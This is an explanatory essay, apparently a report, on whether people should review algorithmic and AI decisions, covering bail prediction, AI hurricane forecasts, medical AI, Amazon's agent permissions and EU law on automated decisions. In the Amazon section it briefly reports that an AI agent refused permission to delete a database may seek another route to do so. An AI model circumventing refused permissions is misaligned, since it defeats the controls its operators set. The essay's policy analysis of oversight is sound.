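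The best-known attempt to deal with that gap, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), studied bail decisions in New York City using data that end in 2013. Judges there had to decide whether an arrested person could go home before trial, and state law required them to consider the risk that the person would not return to court. The team had records on more than 750,000 defendants. They trained a model on part of the data to predict missed court dates from age, current charge and criminal history, then tested it on cases it had not seen.

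In their simulation, the model could cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing missed court dates. A second model, trained only to predict the judges' decisions, also beat the judges, much as Dawes's imitations had.

Nobody can observe whether a jailed person would have come back to court, so the simulation estimates those outcomes from released people with similar records. But judges also see defendants in the courtroom, and the people they jailed may have been riskier than those they released with similar records. If so, the simulation would overstate how well the model performs.

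Kleinberg and colleagues had a partial answer, because courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random and some judges were much more lenient than others. They started with the people whom lenient judges had released, whose outcomes were known. The model picked which of these people to jail, riskiest first, until the release rate fell to that of stricter judges. It still did better than the stricter judges. This test doesn't require guessing what jailed people would have done if released, but it doesn't cover defendants whom even the lenient judges jailed.

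Later research on judges who received risk scores was much less encouraging. From 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score. Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, found only a small rise in releases, which wore off as judges returned to their old habits, and no fall in missed court dates or new arrests. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation. They estimated that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10% did better, so some judges apparently could recognise exceptional cases that the algorithm missed.

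Those findings fit the view that people should override less, but a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, does not. In *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) found that showing a judge the score from a short points-based tool did not significantly improve decisions, and that following the score alone would have made them worse. The tool was far simpler than the New York model. An agency can't infer from the New York result that its own software is the better decision-maker, and has to compare the tool it means to use with human decisions.

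### Hurricanes: experts with excellent feedback

Weather forecasting avoids the problem of missing outcomes, because forecasters can observe what a storm does regardless of what they predicted. It also gives experts nearly ideal conditions for learning. The atmosphere follows physical laws, and forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center find out within days how far off they were.

They are nevertheless less accurate than an AI model at one of their main tasks, predicting a storm's track. According to the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry, Google DeepMind's model predicted tracks better than the Center's official forecasts through September 6, 2026, by as much as 30% at five days (Local 10, *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition*, 2026). AI models had also beaten the official track forecast at nearly every range in 2025 (Local 10, *AI weather models changing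 the hurricane forecast game*, 2026). When Hurricane Isaias approached in October 2026, conventional models at first pointed towards Louisiana, but DeepMind's model pointed from the start to the western Florida Panhandle, where the storm came ashore (Meszaros, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, 2026).

The human forecasters in this contest also used AI. The Center began using AI models in June 2025 and added DeepMind's to some of its blended guidance in 2026, according to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), an AFP report. The official forecast is therefore closer to the work of a person with AI than to that of a person alone, yet it was still less accurate on track than the AI by itself. Evidently, experts can meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions, and so have real knowledge, but still be less accurate than the best available machine.

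DeepMind had less of an advantage on storm strength, where it only kept pace with the official forecast. The best performer was HCCA, the Center's own blend of models, which corrects their biases as it goes. The European forecasting centre's AI model predicted tracks well in 2025 but predicted strength worse than a simple historical average, so someone has to know which model to trust for each quantity.

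Dan Brown, who heads the Center's operations, told AFP that this makes the specialist more important than ever. Individual models' forecasts can change greatly from one run to the next, and an algorithm doesn't work out a storm's current structure from live aircraft and satellite data. A fresh aircraft reading could be the sort of decisive fact Meehl had in mind. But the official track forecast was no more accurate than the model's over the season, which suggests that specialists lost at least as much by departing from the model as they gained from such facts. The gains may still outweigh the losses for particular storms, or for forecasts of strength.

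### Whether doctors make medical AI worse

The argument has become most heated in medicine. In August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argued in JAMA that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, having a doctor correct its errors will probably make care worse. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that they expect AI to be ready to work alone in some clinical tasks, perhaps many, by 2030. The American Medical Association and the American College of Physicians hold that AI should support doctors' decisions, not replace them.

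Some of the essay's evidence comes from medical diagnosis. OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. On 56 hard cases, a Microsoft system reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as physicians, at a lower cost per case.

But the physicians in the Microsoft test had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, add that the cases were chosen for being extremely hard to diagnose, that the physicians were generalists and that Microsoft was testing its own system. The result shows that the AI can solve puzzles most doctors can't, but it gives little idea of how often either would correctly diagnose an ordinary patient with a cough.

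A 2023 randomised trial with real patients provides more useful evidence. People with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. Part of the gain may come from the AI being available every day, unlike a clinic. That hardly matters to the patient, but it means the result doesn't necessarily show that the AI had better judgment.

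All of these comparisons are with doctors working without the AI. Emanuel and his co-authors base their claim that doctors make AI worse on meta-analyses of people working with AI and on two explanations. One is that people, especially highly trained experts, distrust algorithms even after hearing that the algorithm is more accurate. The other is deskilling, the loss of ability through lack of practice. In one study of colonoscopies done without AI, experienced endoscopists found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures before they began using AI routinely and in 22.4% afterwards. Margondai and colleagues treat this result as an early, contested sign of deskilling, because the study covered only nineteen endoscopists and the patients differed between the two periods.

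Neal and Vinod Khosla have a financial interest in the essay's argument, since Neal runs Curai Health, a health AI company, and Vinod has invested in it and in OpenAI. They also concede that most of their evidence comes from simulations and that doctors still match or beat AI on some tasks, including one heart-rhythm diagnosis. The older research on formulas gives chatbots less support than it may seem to, because a language model can give different answers to the same question and so may lack the consistency that made Dawes's sums hard to beat. Still, it is reasonable to claim that where AI has proved better than doctors with real patients, a doctor's review no longer obviously makes care safer.

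### Accurate about what?

The main objection to this line of argument is that predicting a measured proxy accurately is different from achieving the real aim. Admissions committees want good psychologists, and high marks from faculty are only a proxy for that. A bail system is supposed to protect both the public and the liberty of people who have not been convicted, and missed court dates capture only part of that aim.

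Dawes often heard this objection and found it unconvincing. He agreed that results could differ for more distant and important outcomes, but he saw no reason to expect it. Both experts and formulas predict the distant future less accurately, so experts would overtake formulas only if the formulas' accuracy fell faster. He wrote that critics had failed to find an example in 25 years.

A proxy can also be biased against a group. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined software that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The software accurately predicted future medical costs, but the health care system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Predicting costs more accurately would not have fixed this.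 Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Obermeyer and colleagues then worked with the developer on a target that included patients' health, which reduced the bias by 84%. The accuracy camp's best reply is therefore to change a wrong target and run the comparison again. Putting a person in charge doesn't remove the problem, because people use proxies too and rarely write them down. In their bail study, Kleinberg and colleagues also looked beyond a single target. They checked whether the model's gains came at the expense of other things judges might care about, and found that it could reduce every category of crime they measured, including violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities in jailing.

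Hurricane forecasts show how hard it can be to tell which decision-maker is better. Forecasters change the official track gradually, Lowry explains, and accept some loss of accuracy, because officials can't easily plan an evacuation around a forecast that jumps every six hours. As Hurricane Lowell neared Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's forecasts had the smallest track errors overall but shifted erratically. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Hurricane Center who compiled the figures, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner.

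So the 30% gap exists partly because the forecasters chose a different aim. This is a fair defence of them, but it doesn't show that a person must do the smoothing. A program could also damp the model's jumps, and the Center could compare how much warning each method gave the right places.

For some decisions, such as how much to believe the warehouse worker's account of her pain, there is no better prediction target to switch to. A model might be better than any examiner at predicting what most examiners would decide, or whether she will be working in two years. Social Security would still have to decide which of those, if either, should determine whether she gets the benefit.

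## The case that human sign-off often gives false assurance

People who want the more accurate decision-maker to decide worry that reviewers change too many correct answers. Other critics worry that reviewers let too many wrong answers through while managers, courts and claimants assume that somebody is checking. If these critics are right, an agency could fully comply with the sign-off rule and still have little protection against its software's mistakes. Their case rests on three separate arguments from research on control rooms, accidents and government policy.

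### What automation leaves for people to do

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers of industrial plants and aircraft cockpits often automate because they consider the human operator unreliable, yet leave the operator the tasks they do not know how to automate. These tasks are usually watching the system and taking over when it fails.

Bainbridge cites vigilance studies showing that even a highly motivated person can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

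Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. After a long period of only monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like the novice, and may have to take over in an emergency, when the job is harder than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most spending on training. She also reported a concern that early automated plants were relying on people who had learned by running them manually, and that later generations would not have those skills.

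A company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to judge whether those decisions are good, which Bainbridge called an impossible task.

The half-hour limit matters less for an examiner who signs off on AI's written work, because the examiner has to open and sign each decision rather than watch a dial that rarely changes. But the loss of practice matters more, because an examiner who only reviews drafts stops assessing residual functional capacity from scratch, and a new examiner may never learn how.

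Whether the examiner's task is impossible depends on whether she can check the software's output. If a draft mentions a damaged disc, she can look at the scan report, even if the software generally reads files better than she does. If the software estimates a 70% chance that the warehouse worker will recover within a year, she can only compare that with her own prediction, which is probably worse. Bainbridge's argument is therefore strongest for predictions and weakest for the structured, checkable work where the sign-off rule permits AI.

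### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how a person with little control over an automated system can take the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Her account gives a reason to doubt that a reviewer who catches nothing still benefits the claimant by being someone to question.

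One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble and had kept the reactor running. Newspapers still blamed human error. The presidential commission described systemic problems too, but wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures.

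In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. They raised the nose when they needed to lower it, and all 228 people on board died. Elish describes several conditions that made this mistake more likely. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft, so they lacked practice at flying manually, which was Bainbridge's concern. Neither pilot could feel what the other was doing with the controls. The stall warning stopped when the plane's angle became extreme and returned whenever a pilot began to correct it. Under the certification rules, an autopilot is working properly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed.

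Elish also mentions a 2015 Tesla proposal that closely resembles the sign-off rule. The car would change lanes by itself, but only after the driver approved by clicking the turn signal. The click might make the driver look, and it would also mean that the driver had authorised the lane change.

Elish chose these cases to illustrate a pattern, so they don't show how often it occurs. She is also writing about public blame rather than legal liability. Her counterexample is the Therac-25 radiation machine, whose manufacturer got the blame after a software fault caused it to give patients massive overdoses in the mid-1980s. The machine had indicated to technicians that it had not delivered the dose. By the time the press reported the accidents, almost two years after the first one, investigators had already traced the fault.

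Scapegoating is most likely when an accident is sudden and public and someone seems to have had a chance to prevent it. A reviewer's signature makes it look as if the reviewer had that chance. Air Canada had no reviewer to blame for its chatbot's mistake.

### Policies that assume too much

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, bills, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement.

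Green first objects that people mostly can't do what these policies expect. An agency can escape a restriction on "solely" automated decisions by adding a token human step. Discretion helps only if officials know when to overrule the software, and they do so too rarely in some cases and too often in others. Police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct at three times the true rate, while US judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants. None of the policies defines "meaningful" oversight. Explaining the algorithm's output to reviewers is a common suggestion, but it can make them trust wrong answers more.

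The second objection is that a promise of oversight makes a flawed system look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let sentencing judges consult COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green replies that a score is useless if it changes no sentences, because it can improve sentencing only by changing some.

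The promise of human oversight also shifts responsibility to lower-ranking staff. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed a "horrible investigation" rather than the technology, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Because the chief and the vendors chose to put such a system into use, Green holds them more responsible than the officers.

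Green's evidence mostly concerns predictions and risk scores, not written drafts that a reviewer can compare with a file. It also includes an exception in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of a tool's errors. The evidence is too limited to show that human oversight can never work, but it does show that governments shouldn't assume it works without testing it.

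### What Green would require instead

Green doesn't want software to decide everything alone, or governments to give up algorithms. Before adopting one for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to take these steps:

1. Check whether the use crosses a "red line". Green would ban some uses, such as police facial recognition, however accurate they become.
2. Assess how much discretion the decision needs and how far the algorithm deserves trust. To deserve trust, it must be open to inspection and must have passed rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness on this task, with a higher standard where mistakes cost more. If the algorithm is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion, it can decide mostly or entirely alone. If the algorithm is untrustworthy and the decision needs a lot, people decide without it. In mixed cases people decide, and the algorithm plays a part only if research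 shows that it helps.
3. Test people and the algorithm together, first with members of the public and then with practitioners. The tests must show that reviewers can do the job and that decisions improve.
4. Plan how to monitor the arrangement after launch, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities.
5. Publish the justification and the evidence, and get approval from the public or an elected body. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires its city council's approval before a department uses surveillance technology.

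If Social Security followed these steps, well-tested software could probably check the warehouse worker's earnings with little or no human involvement. The sign-off rule would still require a signature for that check, although Green warns that too much human involvement can make such decisions worse. An examiner would assess her residual functional capacity alone unless the agency could show that examiners did better with the software, and an examiner's signature would not be enough to justify using it.

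The proposal holds new tools to a stricter standard than existing practice. Nobody required Social Security's judges to pass such a test, and the wide differences in how often they granted claims suggest that some would have failed. Green answers that an agency that rejects an algorithm can still reform in other ways. Tests before launch may also fail to predict what happens later. In Kentucky, judges gradually went back to their old habits, so the monitoring in step 4 matters as much as the tests. In step 5, an elected council is well placed to decide whether a use is acceptable, but it is less clear that it can judge whether an experiment was sound.

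### Amazon's argument and Amazon's outages

Technology companies have begun to make a similar argument about AI agents, which carry out tasks such as running code or changing a database. In June 2026 Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, compared people who approve agents' actions to an emergency room nurse who responds to every alarm on her first day but becomes less careful after weeks of false alarms. Reviewers start well, he said, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job", according to The Next Web, a technology news site.

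Brandwine would rather limit what agents can do. Amazon bans certain destructive actions, sets maximum permissions for each agent and generates narrower permissions for each task. Every agent has its own identity, and the logs record whom it was acting for. The person who deployed the agent is responsible for what it does, even if they don't approve each step, which Brandwine calls "accountability end to end". He concedes that none of this is foolproof. An agent that tries to delete a database as part of an upgrade and is refused may look for another way to do it.

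He argues from experience and analogy and gives no error rates. He also treats human inconsistency as a weakness, whereas *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a response to Bainbridge, describes variability in human performance as an indispensable asset. An engineer who approves the two-hundredth routine request unread might still notice a strange one that no permission rule covers.

*Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, reserves the final decision for a person before an agent starts a financial transaction or changes valuable live data. But it warns that requiring approval for everything makes approval reflexive and shifts liability to people "placed in a position to fail", much as Elish feared. AWS would give agents more freedom as records build up showing what the agent recommended, what the person decided and what happened. The outcomes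 are essential because someone who approves everything without reading it will always agree with the agent.

In March 2026 several outages hit Amazon's shopping site. Fortune (2026) reported that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, told staff that AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers would need sign-off from more senior colleagues. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers using AI, though Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* presents the extra review as fact. The company says only one outage involved an AI tool, which gave an engineer bad advice based on an outdated internal wiki, and none involved AI-written code. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes a temporary measure that added "controlled friction" to changes in about 335 critical systems.

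In December 2025, an AWS service that helps customers track their costs was interrupted, and the Financial Times blamed one of Amazon's AI coding tools. Amazon blamed "user error" but confirmed that it had added "mandatory peer review for production access", meaning access to live systems. The Stack noted that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access for agents.

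The confirmed review is compatible with Brandwine's argument if access requests are infrequent and important enough for a colleague to consider each one properly. The reported rule for AI-assisted code would be harder to reconcile with it, because junior engineers using AI can produce so many changes that their senior colleagues could soon be approving them by reflex.

The December incident also shows that permissions, the safeguard Brandwine prefers, can fail. An engineer's role had broader permissions than expected, and Amazon's remedy included another human check. "Accountability end to end" could also create a moral crumple zone if the engineer who deploys an agent chose neither its permissions nor the deadline. A commentator at Last Week in AWS accused Amazon of putting more effort into defending AI's reputation than that of its own engineers.

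Amazon also has a commercial interest in reducing human approval, because its AI products are worth more to customers who require less of it. It sells agents and the software to control them, and its products include an AI recruiter that interviews candidates with no human in the loop, according to Platformer's *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns*. Brandwine may still be right, since Bainbridge had similar doubts about human monitoring more than forty years ago. But a customer deciding whether to drop an approval step should ask for error rates with and without it.

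### The reply: design the review properly

Defenders of human review can accept most of these criticisms and conclude that organisations should design reviews better, as the consultancy BCG does. BCG wants qualified reviewers with clear criteria, enough time and an easy way to report errors. It also wants the AI to present evidence against its answer as well as for it. If review would take so long that the project no longer saves money, the organisation should find that out before building the system.

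BCG also proposes comparing reviewers' rejection rate with the AI's error rate in testing. Suppose a company expects 20 wrong answers in every 100, but its reviewers flag only 5. Even if all 5 flags are right, about 15 wrong answers have got through.

Another proposal is to plant errors and tell reviewers afterwards if they missed one. Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Planted errors are less risky if they never take effect and reviewers know about the tests, but too many could lead reviewers to redo all the work. Bainbridge describes a study in which computer assistance made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and had the added work of checking the computer. Planted errors also test reviewers only on the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to plant.

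Green sees promise in having people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's, but notes that training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. Green also objects to some uses as unjust in themselves. Better design can't fix that injustice, and an excellent reviewer might even make such a system harder to oppose.

### Signs of a real check

An organisation, or an outside auditor, can look for these signs that its reviewers are really checking:

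- Reviewers spend enough time on each case. An examiner who signs a decision on a 1,000-page file after ten minutes would have had to read 100 pages a minute.
- The rate of changes fits the AI's known error rate. Few changes are a bad sign if the AI is often wrong, but many changes don't prove that review works, because people also change correct answers.
- Reviewers can open the original records and, in at least some cases, write down their own answer before they see the AI's.
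- Reviewers catch most planted errors, including omissions.
- Reviewers regularly handle some cases without AI, so that they keep the skills they need to judge its work.
- Reviewers can reject an output or stop the system without suffering for it, and the records show that some of them have.

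## The case for keeping some decisions human whatever the accuracy

Some critics would object even if an agency's reviewers showed all of these signs, because they think certain decisions belong to people even where software would make fewer mistakes. They give at least four reasons, which are often treated as one though they apply to different decisions and require different things of the person involved.

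### Four reasons, and what a signature does for each

A person who stands to lose something important deserves an explanation and a hearing. This applies to any decision against someone that depends on disputed facts or on her own account of them. If Social Security stops the warehouse worker's benefit because of her earnings, software can fully explain the decision by stating her pay and the threshold. But a hearing requires someone who listens to her and can change the decision. She gets one if an examiner takes her appeal and decides afresh, even if nobody signed the original decision, but not if an examiner signs a draft without contacting her, however carefully the examiner read it. So this reason requires a person to actually decide the case, but only when someone contests it.

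How soon a claimant should get a hearing depends on what they would suffer while waiting. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required a hearing before a state cut off welfare payments, since the recipient might have nothing else to live on. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it let Social Security stop disability benefits before holding a full hearing. The Court weighed the claimant's loss, the risk of a mistake, how far a hearing would reduce that risk, and the cost to the government. Accuracy is part of that test, so more accurate software would weaken the claim to an early hearing.

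Another argument is that software can't feel guilt or serve a sentence, so if it wrongly jails someone, perhaps nobody fully deserves the blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this a "responsibility gap" in 2004. The argument is strong for acts such as imprisonment, which would be grave wrongs without a good reason, and weak for a mistaken late fee. Having a person approve the decision helps only if they understood it and could have refused. Otherwise they may be blamed for something they had little control over, which Elish calls a "moral crumple zone".

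Public power also needs a legitimate holder. Judges may jail defendants because the law gives them that power and voters can change the law. But when a court uses COMPAS scores, a private company has chosen which facts count and how much. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) warns that agencies buying such systems often hand policy-making to the developer without noticing. The judge keeps formal authority, but signing the decision doesn't show how the company set the weights. If a legislature debated and adopted the weights itself, however, software applying them would have as good a mandate as any official. Legitimacy therefore requires people to make the rules, but it requires a person to decide the individual case only where the law leaves discretion.

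The remaining reason is that nobody should judge a person only by how similar people behaved. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union describes credit scoring as assigning someone to a group with comparable characteristics and assuming that she will act as they did. Suppose software refused the warehouse worker because most 52-year-olds with a damaged disc return to work. An examiner's signature on the refusal would not solve the problem if the examiner knew only the same statistic.

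But people generalise too. An examiner's hunch about who will recover comes from earlier claimants, and Social Security's rules require examiners to consider age and education. Applied strictly, the principle would forbid most of what experts do. A weaker version is more plausible, in which the decision must take account of evidence about her and she must be able to rebut the generalisation. Software that reads her whole file might meet the first requirement better than an examiner who has only ten minutes for it.

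### The objections to "predictive optimization"

Wang and colleagues make a detailed case against one class of automated decisions, which they call predictive optimization. In these decisions, a system uses machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual, and that prediction is used to make a decision about the same individual.

They illustrate this with four ways to automate college admissions. A fixed rule, such as a minimum test score plus one extracurricular, involves no machine learning. A model that imitates admissions officers' past decisions doesn't predict a future event. A model that ranks high schools makes no decision about individuals. Only a model that predicts each applicant's first-year grades meets all three conditions. A model that decided the warehouse worker's claim by predicting whether she will have a job in two years would also meet them, but an earnings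 check would not.

The team searched 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples and studied eight of them closely. The eight include tools that predict child maltreatment, loan repayment, suicide and job performance. COMPAS is also among them, although it only advises judges, so adding a human decision-maker does not exempt a system from the critique. Their seven objections are:

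1. A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A student may be likely to drop out because she is moving to another city, and tutoring won't keep her. Setting a higher bail can itself make a defendant more likely to reoffend.
2. The target differs from the real aim. Arrests stand in for crime, but they also depend on where police patrol.
3. The training data differ from the people the system is used on. One US bail tool learned from 1.5 million cases, yet in some places that use it violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those cases. Its thresholds jail too many people there.
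4. Social outcomes are hard to predict. COMPAS had 137 facts about each defendant and was no more accurate than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. A formula with two facts came close to matching it.
5. Errors fall unequally on different groups, and adjusting the algorithm can't fully fix this.
6. Letting people contest decisions properly takes explanations, staff and appeals, which use up the promised savings. None of the eight systems seemed to offer a satisfactory way to do it.
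7. People adapt to the measure. A proposed scheme would have allocated kidneys partly by predicted years of life after a transplant. Patients would have had less reason to look after their kidneys, since those whose kidneys failed young would have had a better chance of a transplant.

The objection about unequal errors rests on arithmetic. Suppose a tool labels defendants "high risk" or "low risk", and in each of two groups 60% of the high-risk people and 20% of the low-risk people reoffend. The labels are then calibrated, meaning that the stated risk matches the actual reoffending rate. If half of the first group reoffends, the tool must have labelled 75 of every 100 members high risk, including 30 of the 50 who would not reoffend. If 30% of the second group reoffends, it must have labelled 25 of every 100 high risk, including 10 of the 70 who would not. Someone who would not reoffend therefore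 has a 60% chance of being labelled high risk in the first group and about a 14% chance in the second, although the label means the same thing in both.

Wang and colleagues found concrete or partial evidence of every flaw in every system they studied. They conclude that predictive optimization is illegitimate by default, and that developers should justify each use before deployment. They set a higher bar for governments than for companies, and for burdens such as jail than for opportunities. The bar is also higher when the consequences are severe or when people can't escape the decision by going elsewhere.

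All 56 entries in the table are filled in, but the evidence behind them is patchy. All seven entries for the life insurance tool rest on partial or circumstantial evidence, which the team blames partly on secretive developers. The team chose the eight systems for their importance and documentation, so the table can't show how common the flaws are in other systems.

Most of Wang and colleagues' objections to predictive optimization are reasons to expect that a system won't deliver the accuracy, fairness or savings its developer promised. In the abstract of the 2024 version, they write that these concerns cause predictive optimization to "fail on its own terms". A system that succeeded on those terms would escape much of the criticism, so this isn't quite an argument for keeping decisions human whatever the accuracy. As alternatives, they suggest simpler models that people can inspect, reform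 of the institution, published categories, and lotteries among applicants who meet a minimum standard, rather than simply returning the decision to an expert.

### The reply that people have the same faults

Wang and colleagues accept that human judgment is inconsistent, costly, biased and often arbitrary. Most of their objections to automated prediction also apply to human judgment. A judge setting bail is also making a prediction, relies on arrest records, and seldom learns what jail did to the defendant. A judge who moves to a quieter county brings expectations from the old one. Job candidates rehearse for interviews just as they fill their CVs with keywords. A judge whose ratings were equally well calibrated would also produce the same unequal error rates of 60% and 14%, because the arithmetic doesn't depend on who applies the labels.

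Even with this reply, some differences between human and automated decisions remain. A single model repeats its mistake on everyone it scores, whereas an applicant whom one manager misjudges may do better with the next. Wang and colleagues add that people can argue about bias and values while they decide, but a model applies one fixed definition of fairness at scale. This is an advantage of a panel that deliberates, but less clearly of a lone official with 30 files to clear, who may never state a definition.

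People may also reduce the effect of arbitrary choices made in building a model. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in selective college admissions, found no sign that such choices systematically determined applicants' outcomes when human experts made the decisions. The paper warns that this is not a general endorsement of human review, because the result concerns only one possible harm and because, as Green argued, promising oversight can make a flawed system look acceptable.

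The reply does make it harder to put the whole burden of proof on the software. An agency that rejects a tool still has to decide claims somehow, and perhaps nobody has ever justified its existing process. Wang and colleagues partly concede this, allowing that the system might be legitimate if every alternative, including switching it off, would either leave the flaws in place or cause other serious harm.

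### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Lawmakers began limiting automated decisions long before machine learning was common. Under a 1978 French law, courts could not rely solely on automated processing for decisions that assessed someone's behaviour, according to Rijo (2026) in *Explaining automated decision-making*. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, is much broader. It covers decisions about a person "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing a social benefit has legal effects, and the regulation gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as another example of a covered decision. The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) treats the article as a prohibition in principle, so people don't have to invoke it to be protected.

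An organisation may fully automate a decision only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. It must then provide safeguards, including the person's right to have a human intervene, to give their view and to contest the result. Automated decisions that use health data require explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest. A European agency that wanted software alone to decide the warehouse worker's claim would therefore probably need a statute.

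Where its exceptions apply, Article 22 lets software decide first and requires a person to step in only if someone asks. This provides much of what a hearing would, but does little to address the argument about blame.

The leading case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from the German credit agency SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that its clients made the actual decisions.

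The CJEU held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU also wanted to close a loophole. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, and the bank would be unable to explain it because banks generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates it. The CJEU left the German court to decide whether national law provided a valid exception. In a later case, in 2025, the CJEU required organisations to explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. They can no longer refuse just by claiming trade secrecy, and must put that claim before the authority or court.

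Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* stresses that Article 22 still applied to the scores despite the involvement of the banks' employees, because the employees followed the scores for almost all credit decisions. A person who always follows the machine may therefore not count as human involvement under the law.

A test based on agreement, though, would also flag good reviewers if applied mechanically. Suppose software gets 97 claims in 100 right and a conscientious examiner overrules exactly the three mistakes. This examiner follows the software almost as often as a colleague who never opens a file. The court set no percentage, and Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the outcome depended on a factual finding about how banks used the score. A high agreement rate is a good reason to investigate, but a regulator has to look at how the reviewers work to find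 out whether they are deciding anything.

### What regulators accept as meaningful involvement

European data protection authorities said in guidelines adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018 that human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. California's privacy rules set a similar standard for automated decisions, with duties starting in January 2027. Reviewers must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

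The UK has kept the concept of meaningful human involvement but places fewer restrictions on decisions made without it. Since February 2026 it has permitted most significant automated decisions as long as the organisation provides safeguards, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber about €825 million over decisions its software made between 2018 and 2022, after 171 French drivers complained. The software suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and removed them permanently if the ratings stayed low. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said that a human should have reviewed these decisions first, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). The timing matters because a review after the suspension, however thorough, doesn't by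 itself replace the income a driver lost in the meantime. Uber has appealed. It told Reuters that its policies include human reviews, as Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

The European Commission wants to relax Article 22 by turning the right into a list of situations in which automation is allowed, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The proposal would also let a company treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could make the same decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, fears that human intervention would become a formality. The proposal is not yet law. The member states agreed their negotiating position on the wider package in October 2026, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026).

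### The AI Act's overseer

The EU's AI Act approaches the matter through the design of the system. Its Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many tools for hiring, credit scoring and deciding who gets public benefits. The provider must build the system so that the people overseeing it can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
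- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

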